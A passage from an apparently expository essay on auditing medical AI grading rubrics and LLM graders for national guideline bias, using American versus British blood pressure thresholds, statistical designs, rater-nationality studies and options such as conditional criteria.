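For the adult with a confirmed reading of 134/84, the American answer diagnoses stage 1 hypertension and recommends lifestyle changes, then tablets if those aren't enough. The British answer says the reading isn't hypertension, and recommends the same lifestyle changes and another measurement within five years.

Everything else should be identical, including the advice on diet and exercise, the list of symptoms that need urgent care, and the tone. Neither answer should name a guideline or a country, since that could change how the grader treats it.

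The auditor then needs a rubric, and an existing one won't fit a new case, because most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. There are three ways round this:

- For a finished benchmark, the auditor can search the existing conversations for divergent cases and write two answers to each.
- If the physicians are still working, the auditor can ask the developer to include new divergent cases in their next batch.
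- If a model generates the rubrics, as in Baichuan's training, it can write them for new cases on request.

The grader scores both answers three times, once with no country in the conversation, once with the user in the United States, and once with the user in the United Kingdom. Together, the three sets of scores over many cases show more than any one set.

| No country stated | User in the US | User in the UK | Likely meaning |
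|---|---|---|---|
| American answers win | American answers win | British answers win | The default is American, but the scoring adapts to a known country |
| American answers win | American answers win | American answers win | The scoring applies American standards to everyone |
| No clear lean | American answers win | British answers win | There is no default, and the scoring adapts |
| No clear lean | No clear lean | No clear lean | The criteria don't test the difference, or opposite leans cancel out |

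A criterion like "identifies stage 1 hypertension" will give the same verdicts in all three runs. This shows that the criterion doesn't depend on the country, but blaming the author for that would be a little unfair, because they never saw a version of the case that named a country. If the authors are available, the auditor can ask them to revise the rubric for each stated country. An author who forgot about other countries will change the line, but one who doesn't know the British guideline may leave it alone.

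Suppose the American answer wins 70 of 100 pairs when no country is stated. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is about 60% to 78%, which excludes an even split. If neither side had an advantage, a result at least this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

That interval assumes the 100 cases are independent. If they came from only 11 topics, with about nine cases each as in Google's set, one author's habits or one guideline could decide the results of several cases. If the correlation between cases on the same topic were 0.2, the 100 cases would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 54% to 82%. Adding cases on new topics would therefore narrow the interval more than adding cases on the same topics.

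An auditor would need about 780 independent pairs, slightly more than Google's whole regional set, to have an 80% chance of detecting a lean as small as a true American share of 55%.

The auditor should count ties separately. If the American answer wins 70 pairs, the British answer wins 30 and 100 are tied, the rubrics favour the American answer in only 35% of divergent cases and don't distinguish between the answers in half of them. The auditor should also report the average difference in score, because a win by 1 point in 20 usually matters less than a win by 7.

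Comparing only the American and British answers does not show how the rubric scores what may be the best responses to a user whose country is unknown. Two more answers are therefore worth adding to each case. One gives both countries' advice and says where each applies, and the other asks where the user lives before interpreting the reading. If both score below the American answer, the rubric penalises them.

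### Wins that have nothing to do with nationality

One answer can outscore the other for reasons unrelated to its country, such as length. Padding alone may matter less than expected. When Bergamaschi and colleagues more than doubled the length of 200 treatment plans without adding clinical actions, their LLM grader gave 96% of them the same rating as before. But they warn that detailed criteria may reward long checklists of tests and referrals. An auditor should therefore match the two answers on the number of clinical actions as well as word count.

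National skew can be impossible to distinguish from a general preference for more treatment, because guidelines sometimes disagree about how much to do. For the blood pressure reading of 134/84, the American answer includes tablets as a possible next step, while the British answer includes only another measurement. A rubric that always favours more treatment would score the American answer higher even if the physicians who wrote the rubric were all British.

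Control cases can show whether a rubric rewards American practice or just intervention. Under both guidelines, a person with a reading of 115/75 doesn't have hypertension. If the rubric for that case gives a higher score to an answer that also discusses tablets, it is rewarding intervention rather than American practice. The auditor should also include cases where the British guideline recommends more than the American one, such as confirming a high reading outside the clinic. A lean towards American answers is more convincing if it appears both in these cases and in cases where the American guideline recommends more.

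Guidelines can also change after physicians have written the rubric. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US editions of BMJ Best Practice from December 2025 and September 2026. BMJ had revised 283 topics, 140 of them with substantive clinical changes. An auditor who paired a current American guideline with an outdated British one would mistake a difference in age for a national difference. The auditor needs the version of each guideline that was in force when the physicians wrote the rubric, and should separately check whether the advice still holds. If the American guideline has changed since then, an old rubric may favour the British answer only because the two guidelines used to agree.

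Finally, one of the answers may be unsafe. If the person with a reading of 134/84 were also pregnant and had a severe headache, advice to measure again within five years would be bad in any country, and a rubric should reject it. Before scoring, clinicians from both countries should therefore read both answers and remove any case in which one answer could harm the patient. But they shouldn't remove a case only because an answer breaks their own country's guideline, since the test needs those cases. Asking them to write down the specific harm helps prevent this.

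Chance variation in grading is easier to handle, because the auditor can score each answer several times and vary the order of the material given to the grader. In Google's checks, 98.5% of the grader's ratings were identical when it graded the same material again, and 95.5% were identical when the reference answer and the plan swapped places. These checks used general cases, and the researchers say that the grader still needs validation on the regional ones.

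### Guideline preferences in finished models

The same cases can test a finished model instead of a rubric. The auditor counts how often the model's answers follow each country's guideline. If the model prefers American advice, the auditor can't tell why from this count. The preference may come from a rubric reward or from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. If that text contains much more about American guidelines than about others, the model could favor American advice before any physician scores an answer.

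The regional results of Bergamaschi and colleagues show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. They tested seven of Google's Gemini models and measured how often an answer followed the recommendation for the stated region. On average, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions than on the International versions of the same cases. The table also includes two attempts to help the models. Some of its figures are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

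| What the model received | US cases | International cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient description and country | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
| The same, plus web search results | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| The same, plus the correct edition in full | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

The models knew the country, so the gap of 11.1 points measures how much worse they did at following International advice when told that it applied, not which guideline they follow by default. Some answers mentioned NHS services, a 999 ambulance or Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid) but still used criteria more typical of the United States. A reader who checked only the vocabulary would have thought that these answers were adapted to the country.

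The researchers think the models know American medicine better, which would explain why web search helped on the International cases and not on the US ones. But about half the gap remained when the model was given the correct edition. The International cases may be harder in some other way, or the models' tendency to follow American practice may partly override the text. Supplying the wrong region's edition sharply lowered scores on both kinds of case, so the text does affect the models' answers.

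A study of neuroradiology (brain and spine imaging) comes closer to measuring a default. Bazerbachi and co-authors wrote 30 short cases on which American and other guidelines conflict. They gave the cases in English and French to three general models, OpenAI's GPT-o3 (United States), Mistral Large (France) and DeepSeek R1 (China). When the prompt named no guideline, each model followed the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases (90%, 95% confidence interval 74% to 97%).

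When the prompt named a guideline to follow, the models followed non-American guidelines much less reliably than American ones. Giving them the guideline's full text worked best and raised accuracy above 90% for every model. This suggests that the models often didn't know the non-American recommendation well enough to apply it, rather than that they refused to.

A French and a Chinese model both preferred American guidelines, which is evidence that pretraining is a cause. The three companies probably didn't use the same physicians, but all could train on similar online medical text, in which American guidelines are prominent. Bazerbachi also considers imbalanced training data the likely explanation. However, the models could also share this preference because the companies trained on text written by other companies' models or bought data from the same vendors. Thirty cases from one specialty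 are also a small basis for a general claim about medicine.

The developer's country seems to affect what a model knows. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) introduced CPGBench in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. It covers 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and turned each into a simulated conversation between a patient and a doctor. In one task, eight models had to spot the recommendation in the conversation and name the guideline it came from. In another, the conversation stopped just before the doctor gave the advice, and a grader checked whether the model's reply included it.

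The models spotted 71% to 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63%. They named the correct guideline in 4% to 30% of cases, and most did better with British, American and World Health Organization guidelines than with others. OpenAI's GPT-5 named more guideline titles than the DeepSeek and Qwen models for most regions but not for mainland China. The researchers suspect that the Chinese companies trained their models more thoroughly on Chinese guidelines. A model can recognise its own country's guidelines and still give American advice when nobody names a country, so these results are consistent with the neuroradiology study.

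CPGBench can't measure that default because it doesn't compare conflicting recommendations for the same patient. Its national collections also cover different parts of medicine. Most of the Australian recommendations are in internal medicine, while 45% of the World Health Organization's concern prevention. A model might therefore score higher on one country's guidelines because their subjects are easier. And when two countries' recommendations agree, a single reply can satisfy both, so a model with no preference for American guidelines could still score high on them.

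### Isolating the effect of the reward

An auditor can separate the effect of the reward from that of pretraining by testing the same model before and after rubric training. The auditor gives both versions the same cases on which guidelines disagree, without stating a country, and records which guideline each answer follows. Pretraining can't explain a difference between the versions, because it was the same for both.

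Suppose the model gives the American advice in 70 of 100 cases before training and in 80 afterwards. To test for an effect, the auditor looks at the cases where the answer changed. If 15 answers switched to the American advice and 5 switched away from it, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. That would be moderate evidence of an effect, and the auditor should repeat the test with several answers per case, since a model can change its answer between runs without any training.

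The change might still come from something other than the physicians' national habits. Rubric training often makes answers longer, and a longer answer may mention tablets more often. One control is a third version of the model, trained for the same time on the same rubrics but without the criteria that depend on the country. If that version moves just as far towards American advice, those criteria aren't responsible.

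A model that already gives the American advice in 90 of 100 cases can't become much more American. Because of this ceiling, an American rubric could appear to have no effect even though it rewards American answers. It is better to train two copies of one model, each on rubrics from a different national pool.

Both copies would start from the same point and train on the same prompts. One would train with rubrics by physicians practising in the United States, and the other with rubrics by physicians practising in the United Kingdom. The two pools of physicians should have the same mix of specialties, write roughly the same number of criteria and assign the same total number of points. The grader and all the training settings should also match. After training, both copies would answer a fresh set of cases on which the national guidelines disagree.

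| Version of the model (hypothetical results) | American advice in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 90 |
| After training on American rubrics | 92 |
| After training on British rubrics | 55 |

Here, the second copy shows that the choice of pool made a difference of 37 cases, and that an American pool can preserve a default that a British pool would have weakened. Comparing the model only before and after American training would suggest that the rubrics hardly mattered.

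Two pools may differ for reasons other than nationality, just as parallel expert panels in one country sometimes disagreed, so the experiment needs another copy trained on rubrics from a second American pool. If the two American copies differ by 5 cases and the British copy differs from both by more than 30, chance differences between groups of physicians are unlikely to explain the British result. Repeating each training run several times with different random starting conditions would show how much the results vary when the rubrics are identical.

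A version of the test without training takes less compute. The model answers each divergent case 16 times, and the grader picks the best answer under each pool's rubric. If the American rubrics mostly select American advice and the British rubrics mostly select British advice, training on them would probably push the model the same way. The test can't show how far the model would move or whether the effect would spread to topics the rubrics don't cover. It also fails if none of the 16 answers contains the British advice.

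Google's regional study, the neuroradiology study, CPGBench and JHealthBench-L don't make these comparisons. CPGBench unintentionally comes close because it tests Baichuan-M2, which Baichuan trained with rubric rewards. Baichuan-M2 followed 49% of the recommendations, compared with 46% for Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. But Tan and colleagues point out that Baichuan built Baichuan-M2 from the earlier Qwen2.5-32B, which they didn't test. The 3-point difference could therefore come from the rubric training, the change of base model or Baichuan's other training data. Even a comparison with the right base model wouldn't measure how models handle conflicting guidelines.

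### Matched models in the Japanese benchmark

JHealthBench-L offers the closest existing comparison of training stages. Hisada and colleagues chose some of their 18 models as pairs in which one model was built from the other or trained differently. They compared how well the models in each pair met the criteria in the localised rubrics, including the 335 adapted to Japanese healthcare.

Several pairs involve Swallow, a family of models made by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further on Japanese text. Swallow comes in sizes of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with one version that had supervised fine-tuning on example answers and another that had additional reinforcement learning on conversation. The other pairs involve LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model with and without training to reason before answering, and Weblab-MedLLM, which adds Japanese medical training to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

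| Change in training | Japan-specific criteria | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 to Swallow with fine-tuning, 8 billion | +0.174* | +0.106* |
| Qwen3 to Swallow with reinforcement learning, 8 billion | +0.181* | +0.099* |
| Qwen3 to Swallow with fine-tuning, 32 billion | +0.064 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3 to Swallow with reinforcement learning, 32 billion | +0.076* | +0.026 |
| Adding reinforcement learning to Swallow, 8 billion | +0.007 | −0.007 |
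| Adding reinforcement learning to Swallow, 32 billion | +0.013 | +0.024 |
| LLM-jp-4 without reasoning to with reasoning | +0.136* | +0.130* |
| gpt-oss-120b to Weblab-MedLLM | +0.014 | +0.027 |

An asterisk marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The gain of 0.174 on the Japan-specific criteria is large because the original 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.211 on them. The 8-billion-parameter Swallow model also gained more on these criteria than overall, so it didn't just become better at answering health questions in general. The additional reinforcement learning added almost nothing.

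These results are consistent with the idea that a model's national knowledge comes mainly from its training text, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Both Swallow versions were also fine-tuned, which could account for some of the gain. At 32 billion parameters, the gains on Japan-specific criteria were less than half as large. The bigger Qwen3 model started from a higher score, 0.301, so it may already have had more knowledge of Japanese medicine.

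Local medical text may not always help. Weblab-MedLLM's developers used synthetic data based on Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and examinations, yet its score on the Japan-specific criteria rose by only 0.014, which could be chance. This comparison is weaker than the others because it covers a single pair of models, which ran in different compressed formats.

The reasoning version of LLM-jp-4 shows that later training can also affect scores. Its score rose by 0.136 on the Japan-specific criteria, but it rose by nearly the same amount overall, so the improvement doesn't seem specific to Japan. A model that reasons for longer may just include more of what it had already learned.

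Rubric rewards may still be able to change a national default, even though Swallow's gains were small. Its reinforcement learning was meant to improve conversation, and nothing suggests that the reward favoured Japanese medical advice over foreign advice. A reward that gives 7 points for one country's diagnosis pushes a model towards that country's advice much more directly. The conversations were also in Japanese, so these scores don't measure a default for users whose country is unknown.

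## Comparing graders from different countries

An auditor who can see each physician's grades can also check whether physicians from different countries grade the same answers differently. HealthBench's released grades don't include the graders' countries, but an analysis of them seems at first to be evidence against national skew.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases across the 60,896 judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then divided the variance of the verdicts into three parts.

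| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row covers only differences in overall strictness, and the second covers how much easier some criteria are to meet than others. The third includes both physicians' reactions to particular answers and plain inconsistency.

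If nationality strongly influenced grading, one might expect the physician's identity to explain more than 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusual graders don't explain it either.

The analysis has no country variable. Its 34 consensus criteria cover general behaviours, such as asking for missing context, hedging appropriately and referring emergencies. National habits could affect when a physician sends someone to hospital, but a blood pressure threshold of 130/80 would rarely matter for these criteria.

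94.1% of cases have exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one against one. Even if the auditor knew that one grader was American and the other British, they couldn't tell from a single disagreement whether it came from nationality or personal opinion.

### How a small disagreement can decide the default

Suppose that 80% of the graders follow guideline A and 20% follow guideline B. Suppose also that on 5% of the criteria, all the A graders give one verdict and all the B graders give the other, while nationality makes no difference on the remaining 95%.

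Two randomly chosen graders come from different groups 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The divided criteria therefore raise the overall disagreement rate by:

**0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points**

This assumes the physicians would otherwise have agreed on those criteria. If they would have disagreed at the average rate of 22.5%, the increase is only 0.5 points.

The effect on the variance is small too. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is the share of one verdict times the share of the other, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on a divided criterion. Averaged over all criteria, this comes to 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, or 4.4% of HealthBench's total variance of 0.1807.

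Hardly any of that 4.4% would appear as a difference between physicians. If the A physicians gave the more favourable verdict on every divided criterion, their overall share of "met" verdicts would be 5 percentage points higher, which would account for 0.2% of the total variance. If they were more favourable on half of these criteria and less favourable on the rest, the two groups would look equally strict.

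Yet a vote would select guideline A for nearly all of these criteria. It would do so every time if the whole pool voted, 94% of the time with five random graders, and 90% with three. With two graders, both follow A in 64% of cases and both follow B in only 4%. A national skew can therefore have almost no visible effect on the disagreement statistics and still determine the default guideline.

In the main HealthBench analysis, such an effect would fall mostly within the 81.8% of variance. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model that allows physicians to differ in how they apply each criterion. This halved the share of variance that the criterion explained and left the 81.8% unchanged. Roughly 8% of the variance therefore seems to come from physicians applying the same criterion differently, which is more than the 4.4% in the example. Nationality, specialty and personal habit could all contribute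 to this.

To investigate this, OpenAI could add each physician's country of practice to its own copy of the data and repeat the analysis. It would not need to publish anyone's country.

### Modelling country and criterion together

The auditor needs to look for a country-by-criterion interaction, which is a difference between countries that varies by criterion. Exam researchers call the equivalent problem differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it as people of equal ability from different groups having systematically different chances of answering a question correctly. In grading, it means that American and British physicians who are equally strict overall have different chances of marking the same answer as "met" on a given criterion.

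Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, to separate the influences on a rating. With one extra term for the country, their model becomes:

**log-odds of "met" = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the grader + country shift**

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "met" to the chance of "not met". A country shift of zero means the graders' country makes no difference to that verdict.

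The auditor should estimate a separate shift for each combination of criterion and answer. For the adult with a reading of 134/84, American graders applying the vague criterion "gives appropriate advice about the blood pressure reading" would probably favour the American answer, and British graders the British one. A single shift for the criterion would average these opposite preferences to about zero, making the criterion look neutral.

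Criteria on which the guidelines agree, such as "recommends regular exercise", help measure each grader's general severity. If British graders mark fewer answers as "met" even on those criteria, they are probably stricter overall, and the model can allow for that when it estimates the shifts on cases where the guidelines differ.

Grades alone won't reveal a problem with a specific criterion such as "identifies stage 1 hypertension". The auditor should also ask each grader whether the criterion is right for a user whose country is unknown, and analyse the replies in the same way.

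A simple way to estimate the shifts is to fit a logistic regression for each item, with the grader's overall severity and country as predictors. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* used this method on exam questions and flagged shifts larger than 0.6 log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. One of its two flagged questions had an estimated shift of 76.61, which is implausibly large. Ordinary logistic regression can produce such estimates when one group nearly always gives the same response, and a criterion that split graders completely by country would cause the same failure. A Bayesian model avoids this by pulling extreme estimates towards zero.

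Each grader judges many answers and each answer has many graders, so the verdicts aren't independent, and the model also has to account for this. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) recommends Bayesian multilevel models for this reason, because they can estimate variation between raters, conversations and groups at the same time.

### Rater nationality in AI safety research

Researchers have recruited raters from several countries to study whether people find AI output unsafe or offensive. Their study designs are useful for comparing physician graders, but their results can't predict how much physicians will differ. Most of the raters were members of the public, who may disagree because of their values rather than clinical guidelines.

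In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and their countries. They distinguish crossed designs, in which raters from different countries judge the same items, from nested designs, in which each culture's raters judge their own items. A nested design can't show whether the raters or the items caused a difference in ratings.

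| Dataset | Raters | Ratings per item | Who judged what |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 60–70 | Both countries judged the same conversations, though each rater saw only some |
| DICES-350 | 123, all in the US | 123 | Everyone judged every conversation |
| D3 | 4,309 from 21 countries | About 24 | At least three raters from each of eight regions judged each item |
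| PRISM | About 1,300 from 10 or more countries | 1 | Each rater judged his or her own conversation with a chatbot |

The first two come from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, who note that most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. They used far more to compare groups reliably and simulate smaller panels by resampling. They also removed 13 raters from DICES-990 and 19 from DICES-350 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Excluding raters for poor work is safer than excluding them for disagreeing with the majority, which could remove the minority country's physicians.

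*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) recruited at least 450 people per region for D3, a dataset that measures offensiveness. It aimed for 100 people per country but fell short in South Korea and Qatar. An auditor might have similar trouble finding physicians in small countries.

Saakyan and colleagues' results resemble the 5% example. Adding the raters' cultural zone to a model significantly improved its fit in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average. Even so, roughly 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, meaning that a group of raters without enough cultural diversity would probably label them safe even though people from some cultures consider them unsafe.

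A rater's country of birth or longest residence can reflect their values better than their current country of residence, because recent immigrants may keep their earlier values. An auditor of medical rubrics should instead use the country where the physician currently practices, because it determines the home guideline.

Before attributing a difference to country, the auditor should check how large a difference chance could produce. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means the group makes no difference. It then shuffles the raters' group labels many times to see how often random groups produce an equally extreme result. In D3, the ratio was 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, both significant, and 1.00 for China and culturally related countries. For medical rubrics,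 the auditor should calculate the ratio on divergent cases only, since averaging over all criteria would hide the effect again.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) made a similar check by comparing agreement between pairs of countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of annotators. Annotators from culturally distant countries agreed significantly less than the random groups did, while those from closely related countries agreed relatively well.

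Smaller differences between countries take more physicians to detect. If 80% of American and 20% of British physicians mark an answer as "met", about 10 physicians from each country give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures are 70% and 50%, the auditor needs about 93 from each country for the same chance.

Testing many verdicts at once requires more graders. With 200 verdicts and no real differences, about 10 would look significant by chance at the 5% threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Detecting the difference between 80% and 20% takes about 22 physicians per country at a stricter threshold of 0.1%.

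A feasible study could have 20 American and 20 British physicians, with matching specialties, each grade 100 answers to divergent cases and 50 to control cases. With one criterion per answer, the study would produce 6,000 judgments, about a tenth of HealthBench's total. It would reliably detect large differences on individual criteria, but would need to pool similar criteria to detect smaller ones.

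Having each physician regrade some answers later would also help. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

### The LLM as one more grader

The same method works for an LLM grader, because its verdicts can go into the statistical model alongside the physicians'. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with nine LLMs rating hate speech. A scale built only from the LLMs' ratings put the comments in almost the same order as a human scale (rank correlation 0.916), but the LLMs had much higher thresholds than humans did for items such as dehumanisation and genocide. An LLM grader could likewise agree with physicians overall and still treat a few criteria very differently.

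Developers usually validate an LLM grader by comparing it with physicians. In the German study by Philipp and colleagues, the best of nine LLM graders, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A typical physician reached 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine physicians.

The ten physicians co-authored the study, and all have German affiliations. Their agreement with an LLM grader therefore can't reveal a German skew, because a grader that applied German standards everywhere would agree with them most, while one that correctly applied another country's standard would appear to make mistakes.

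Following another country's guidelines would lower a grader's overall agreement only slightly. Suppose that national guidelines differ on 5% of verdicts, and that a grader contradicts German physicians on all of these but agrees with them on 88% of the rest. Its overall agreement would be 83.6%, close to the 84.5% agreement between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and the German consensus. An auditor might therefore mistake the foreign default for slightly weaker grading.

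HealthBench's own check has the same limitation. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agrees with HealthBench's physicians about as well as the physicians agree with one another. The share of physicians from each country is unknown, so this agreement could arise partly because GPT-4.1 follows the guideline used in the majority's home country.

The risk is greatest with vague criteria such as "follows current guidelines". If an LLM judged these criteria by an American guideline, American physicians would agree with its verdicts, and the developer would treat that agreement as validation. The auditor should instead report the LLM's agreement with each country's physicians separately, using only cases where the countries' guidelines differ.

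Philipp and colleagues compared each LLM's verdicts with those of unrelated LLMs on the same answers, and found that four of five LLMs rated their own answers more favourably, by 8 to 16 percentage points. If a model gives American advice by default, this preference could reinforce that advice when the model grades itself during training, as in one of the runs by Ye and colleagues.

LLM graders also rarely decline to judge. In the German study, the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine LLMs abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and two of the strongest never abstained. The instructions allowed abstention only for lack of expertise, so the study didn't test whether graders abstain when the user's country is missing. However, a grader that nearly always gives a verdict will probably pick a national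 standard even when the right response is that it depends on where the user lives.

### Whether graders respond to the answer and the criterion

Some LLM graders may give too little weight to the answer they are grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict an LLM grader's verdicts on HealthBench from the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the grader ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

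Two further experiments tested the grader more directly. In the first, another model wrote pairs of answers, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

In the second, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. The problem is probably smaller than these low figures suggest, because some answers fail both versions. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin meets neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin".

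The grader in all these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, and another small model wrote the reversed texts. Stronger graders may do much better, but the results show that an auditor can't assume a grader will respond to a change in its instructions, including a change of country.

### Changing only the stated country

To find an LLM grader's own default, an auditor can have it grade the same answers against the same vague criterion several times, changing only one sentence about where the user lives. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) offers a template from education. Researchers asked models how difficult exam questions were and changed only the country in the prompt. Changing the country mainly shifted the estimates for individual questions rather than producing a large overall change. An auditor should therefore examine each case separately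 instead of relying on average scores.

The hypothetical results below show how often each grader marks the criterion "follows current guidelines" as met for the 134/84 case.

| Answer | No country | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| American advice | 85% | 95% | 25% |
| British advice | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Only advice that both guidelines support | 96% | 96% | 95% |

This grader can apply either guideline but uses the American one when the country is missing. The third answer shows that mentioning the United Kingdom doesn't make the grader stricter in general. The auditor should add a run with an irrelevant sentence, such as "the user lives in a flat", to check whether any extra text changes the verdicts. The auditor also needs to repeat the runs, because LLM graders sometimes give different verdicts on identical material, as in the Japanese benchmark.

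A grader whose verdicts stay the same whatever the country may still be biased. It may not have learned the British guideline, or it may give too little weight to the country. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found the second problem when four models predicted people's life satisfaction from descriptions that included their country. All four substantially understated the differences between countries.

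The auditor can distinguish these explanations by adding the British threshold of 140/90 to the criterion. If the grader now accepts the British answer and rejects the American one, it can apply the threshold but previously either lacked it or failed to link it to the country. If its verdicts still don't change, it isn't following the criterion, and its scores are unreliable for reasons beyond nationality.

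Asking an LLM to play a British physician is not a substitute for recruiting British physicians. Saakyan and colleagues found that LLMs didn't reliably reproduce the judgments of raters from different cultures, even after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models could, however, identify items on which those raters would disagree, so an auditor with a small budget could use one to choose which cases the physicians should grade.

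## Correcting or declaring the default

Suppose an audit finds that a set of rubrics favours American answers when a case names no country. In the 134/84 case, 13 of the 20 positive points reward advice that the American and British guidelines share, and the other 7 go to "identifies stage 1 hypertension". The developer has five main options, some of which work well together.

| Option | What happens to the 7-point line | Main cost | How it can fail |
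|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit more widely | The new mix of authors and voters decides | Recruitment | One guideline still wins each vote |
| Write conditional criteria | A second line covers the other threshold | Longer rubrics and answers | The grader may ignore the condition |
| Link criteria to guidelines | It cites the AHA/ACC guideline and its version | Finding and updating sources | Someone still has to choose the guideline |
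| Keep national rubrics | Each country has its own line | Physician time for every country | No rubric fits a user whose country is unknown |
| Keep one guideline and declare it | It stays, with the guideline's name added | Little beyond the disclosure | Users elsewhere get foreign advice |

### Recruiting more widely

Recruiting physicians from more countries improves a project's coverage. American authors may not think of malaria when a patient has a fever, and a British colleague can tell them that the 7-point line is wrong in Britain. But under majority voting, each rubric line still follows only one guideline. If new recruits cut the share of physicians who follow the 130/80 threshold from 70% to 40%, most panels would choose 140/90, and American users would get advice based on a foreign guideline. With an even split, the threshold would depend on who sat on each panel.

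In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) found that some HealthBench criteria assumed an American user, even though the benchmark's physicians had practised in 60 countries. They tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot that a Mumbai charity developed for women in an underserved community, on HealthBench questions about sexual and reproductive health. The automated grader gave its 244 answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers rated several of them highly.

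One user asked about the laws on breastfeeding in public. Myna Bolo replied that India doesn't prohibit it, but the criterion required the reply to mention American legal protections and say that laws vary between countries. For a question about the cost of an IUD, the criterion required the reply to mention American insurance coverage and give a price in dollars.

Two of the paper's authors selected these examples, which don't show how common the problem is. The grader also could not have known that Myna Bolo's users live in India, and the same answer would have been of little use to a woman in Texas. A fairer criterion would reward an answer for stating the law and naming the country where it applies.

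### Conditional criteria and asking for the country

In the 134/84 case, the developer could replace the American line with two lines worth 7 points each: "says that this is stage 1 hypertension under the American guideline" and "says that this is below the British threshold for hypertension". The rubric then has 27 positive points. An answer with the shared advice and both statements scores 27/27. An answer with the shared advice and only one of the statements scores 20/27, or 0.74, whichever country it names. An answer that gives the shared advice but diagnoses stage 1 hypertension without attributing the diagnosis to the American guideline scores 13/27, or 0.48.

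When a case names a country, the developer should also remove lines that don't apply there before calculating the score. Otherwise, if the user lives in Leeds, a correct British answer would score only 0.74, because the American line's points would remain in the denominator. Training would then encourage the model to tell British users about American stages.

Putting both statements in one line would save space, but an answer with only one of them correct would earn nothing. Under HealthBench's grading instructions, which Hisada and colleagues reprint, a line with several requirements counts as met only if the answer meets all of them. *Are We Grading Properly* (2026) investigates grading failures from such bundled criteria by splitting them and grading the same answers again.

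*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in Kenya, contains a good example of a conditional criterion. Because of "Kenya's epidemiological context", its graders treat a missing malaria test as a critical omission when a patient has a fever and no clear site of infection. The rule also cites a page of the World Health Organization's malaria guidelines. A developer in Norway could see immediately that the rule doesn't apply there.

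Conditional criteria make answers longer, though not by much for blood pressure. One sentence about the 130/80 threshold and another about 140/90 would cover the American, British, Japanese and both European guidelines. Prices vary far more between countries than these thresholds do. A HealthBench criterion on the cost of IVF required estimates for the United States, the United Kingdom, Europe, Asia and Africa, and any one user could ignore most of them.

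The model can keep its answer short by asking where the user lives. For an otherwise healthy adult at low risk with a blood pressure of 134/84, the delay from asking does no harm, because neither guideline recommends starting tablets that day. But someone with crushing chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance" before any question about guidelines. The rubric should reward the question only when the guidelines differ, and only after any urgent advice. It should also keep the points for advice the guidelines share, so that a model can't earn full credit just by asking.

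### Linking criteria to versioned guidelines

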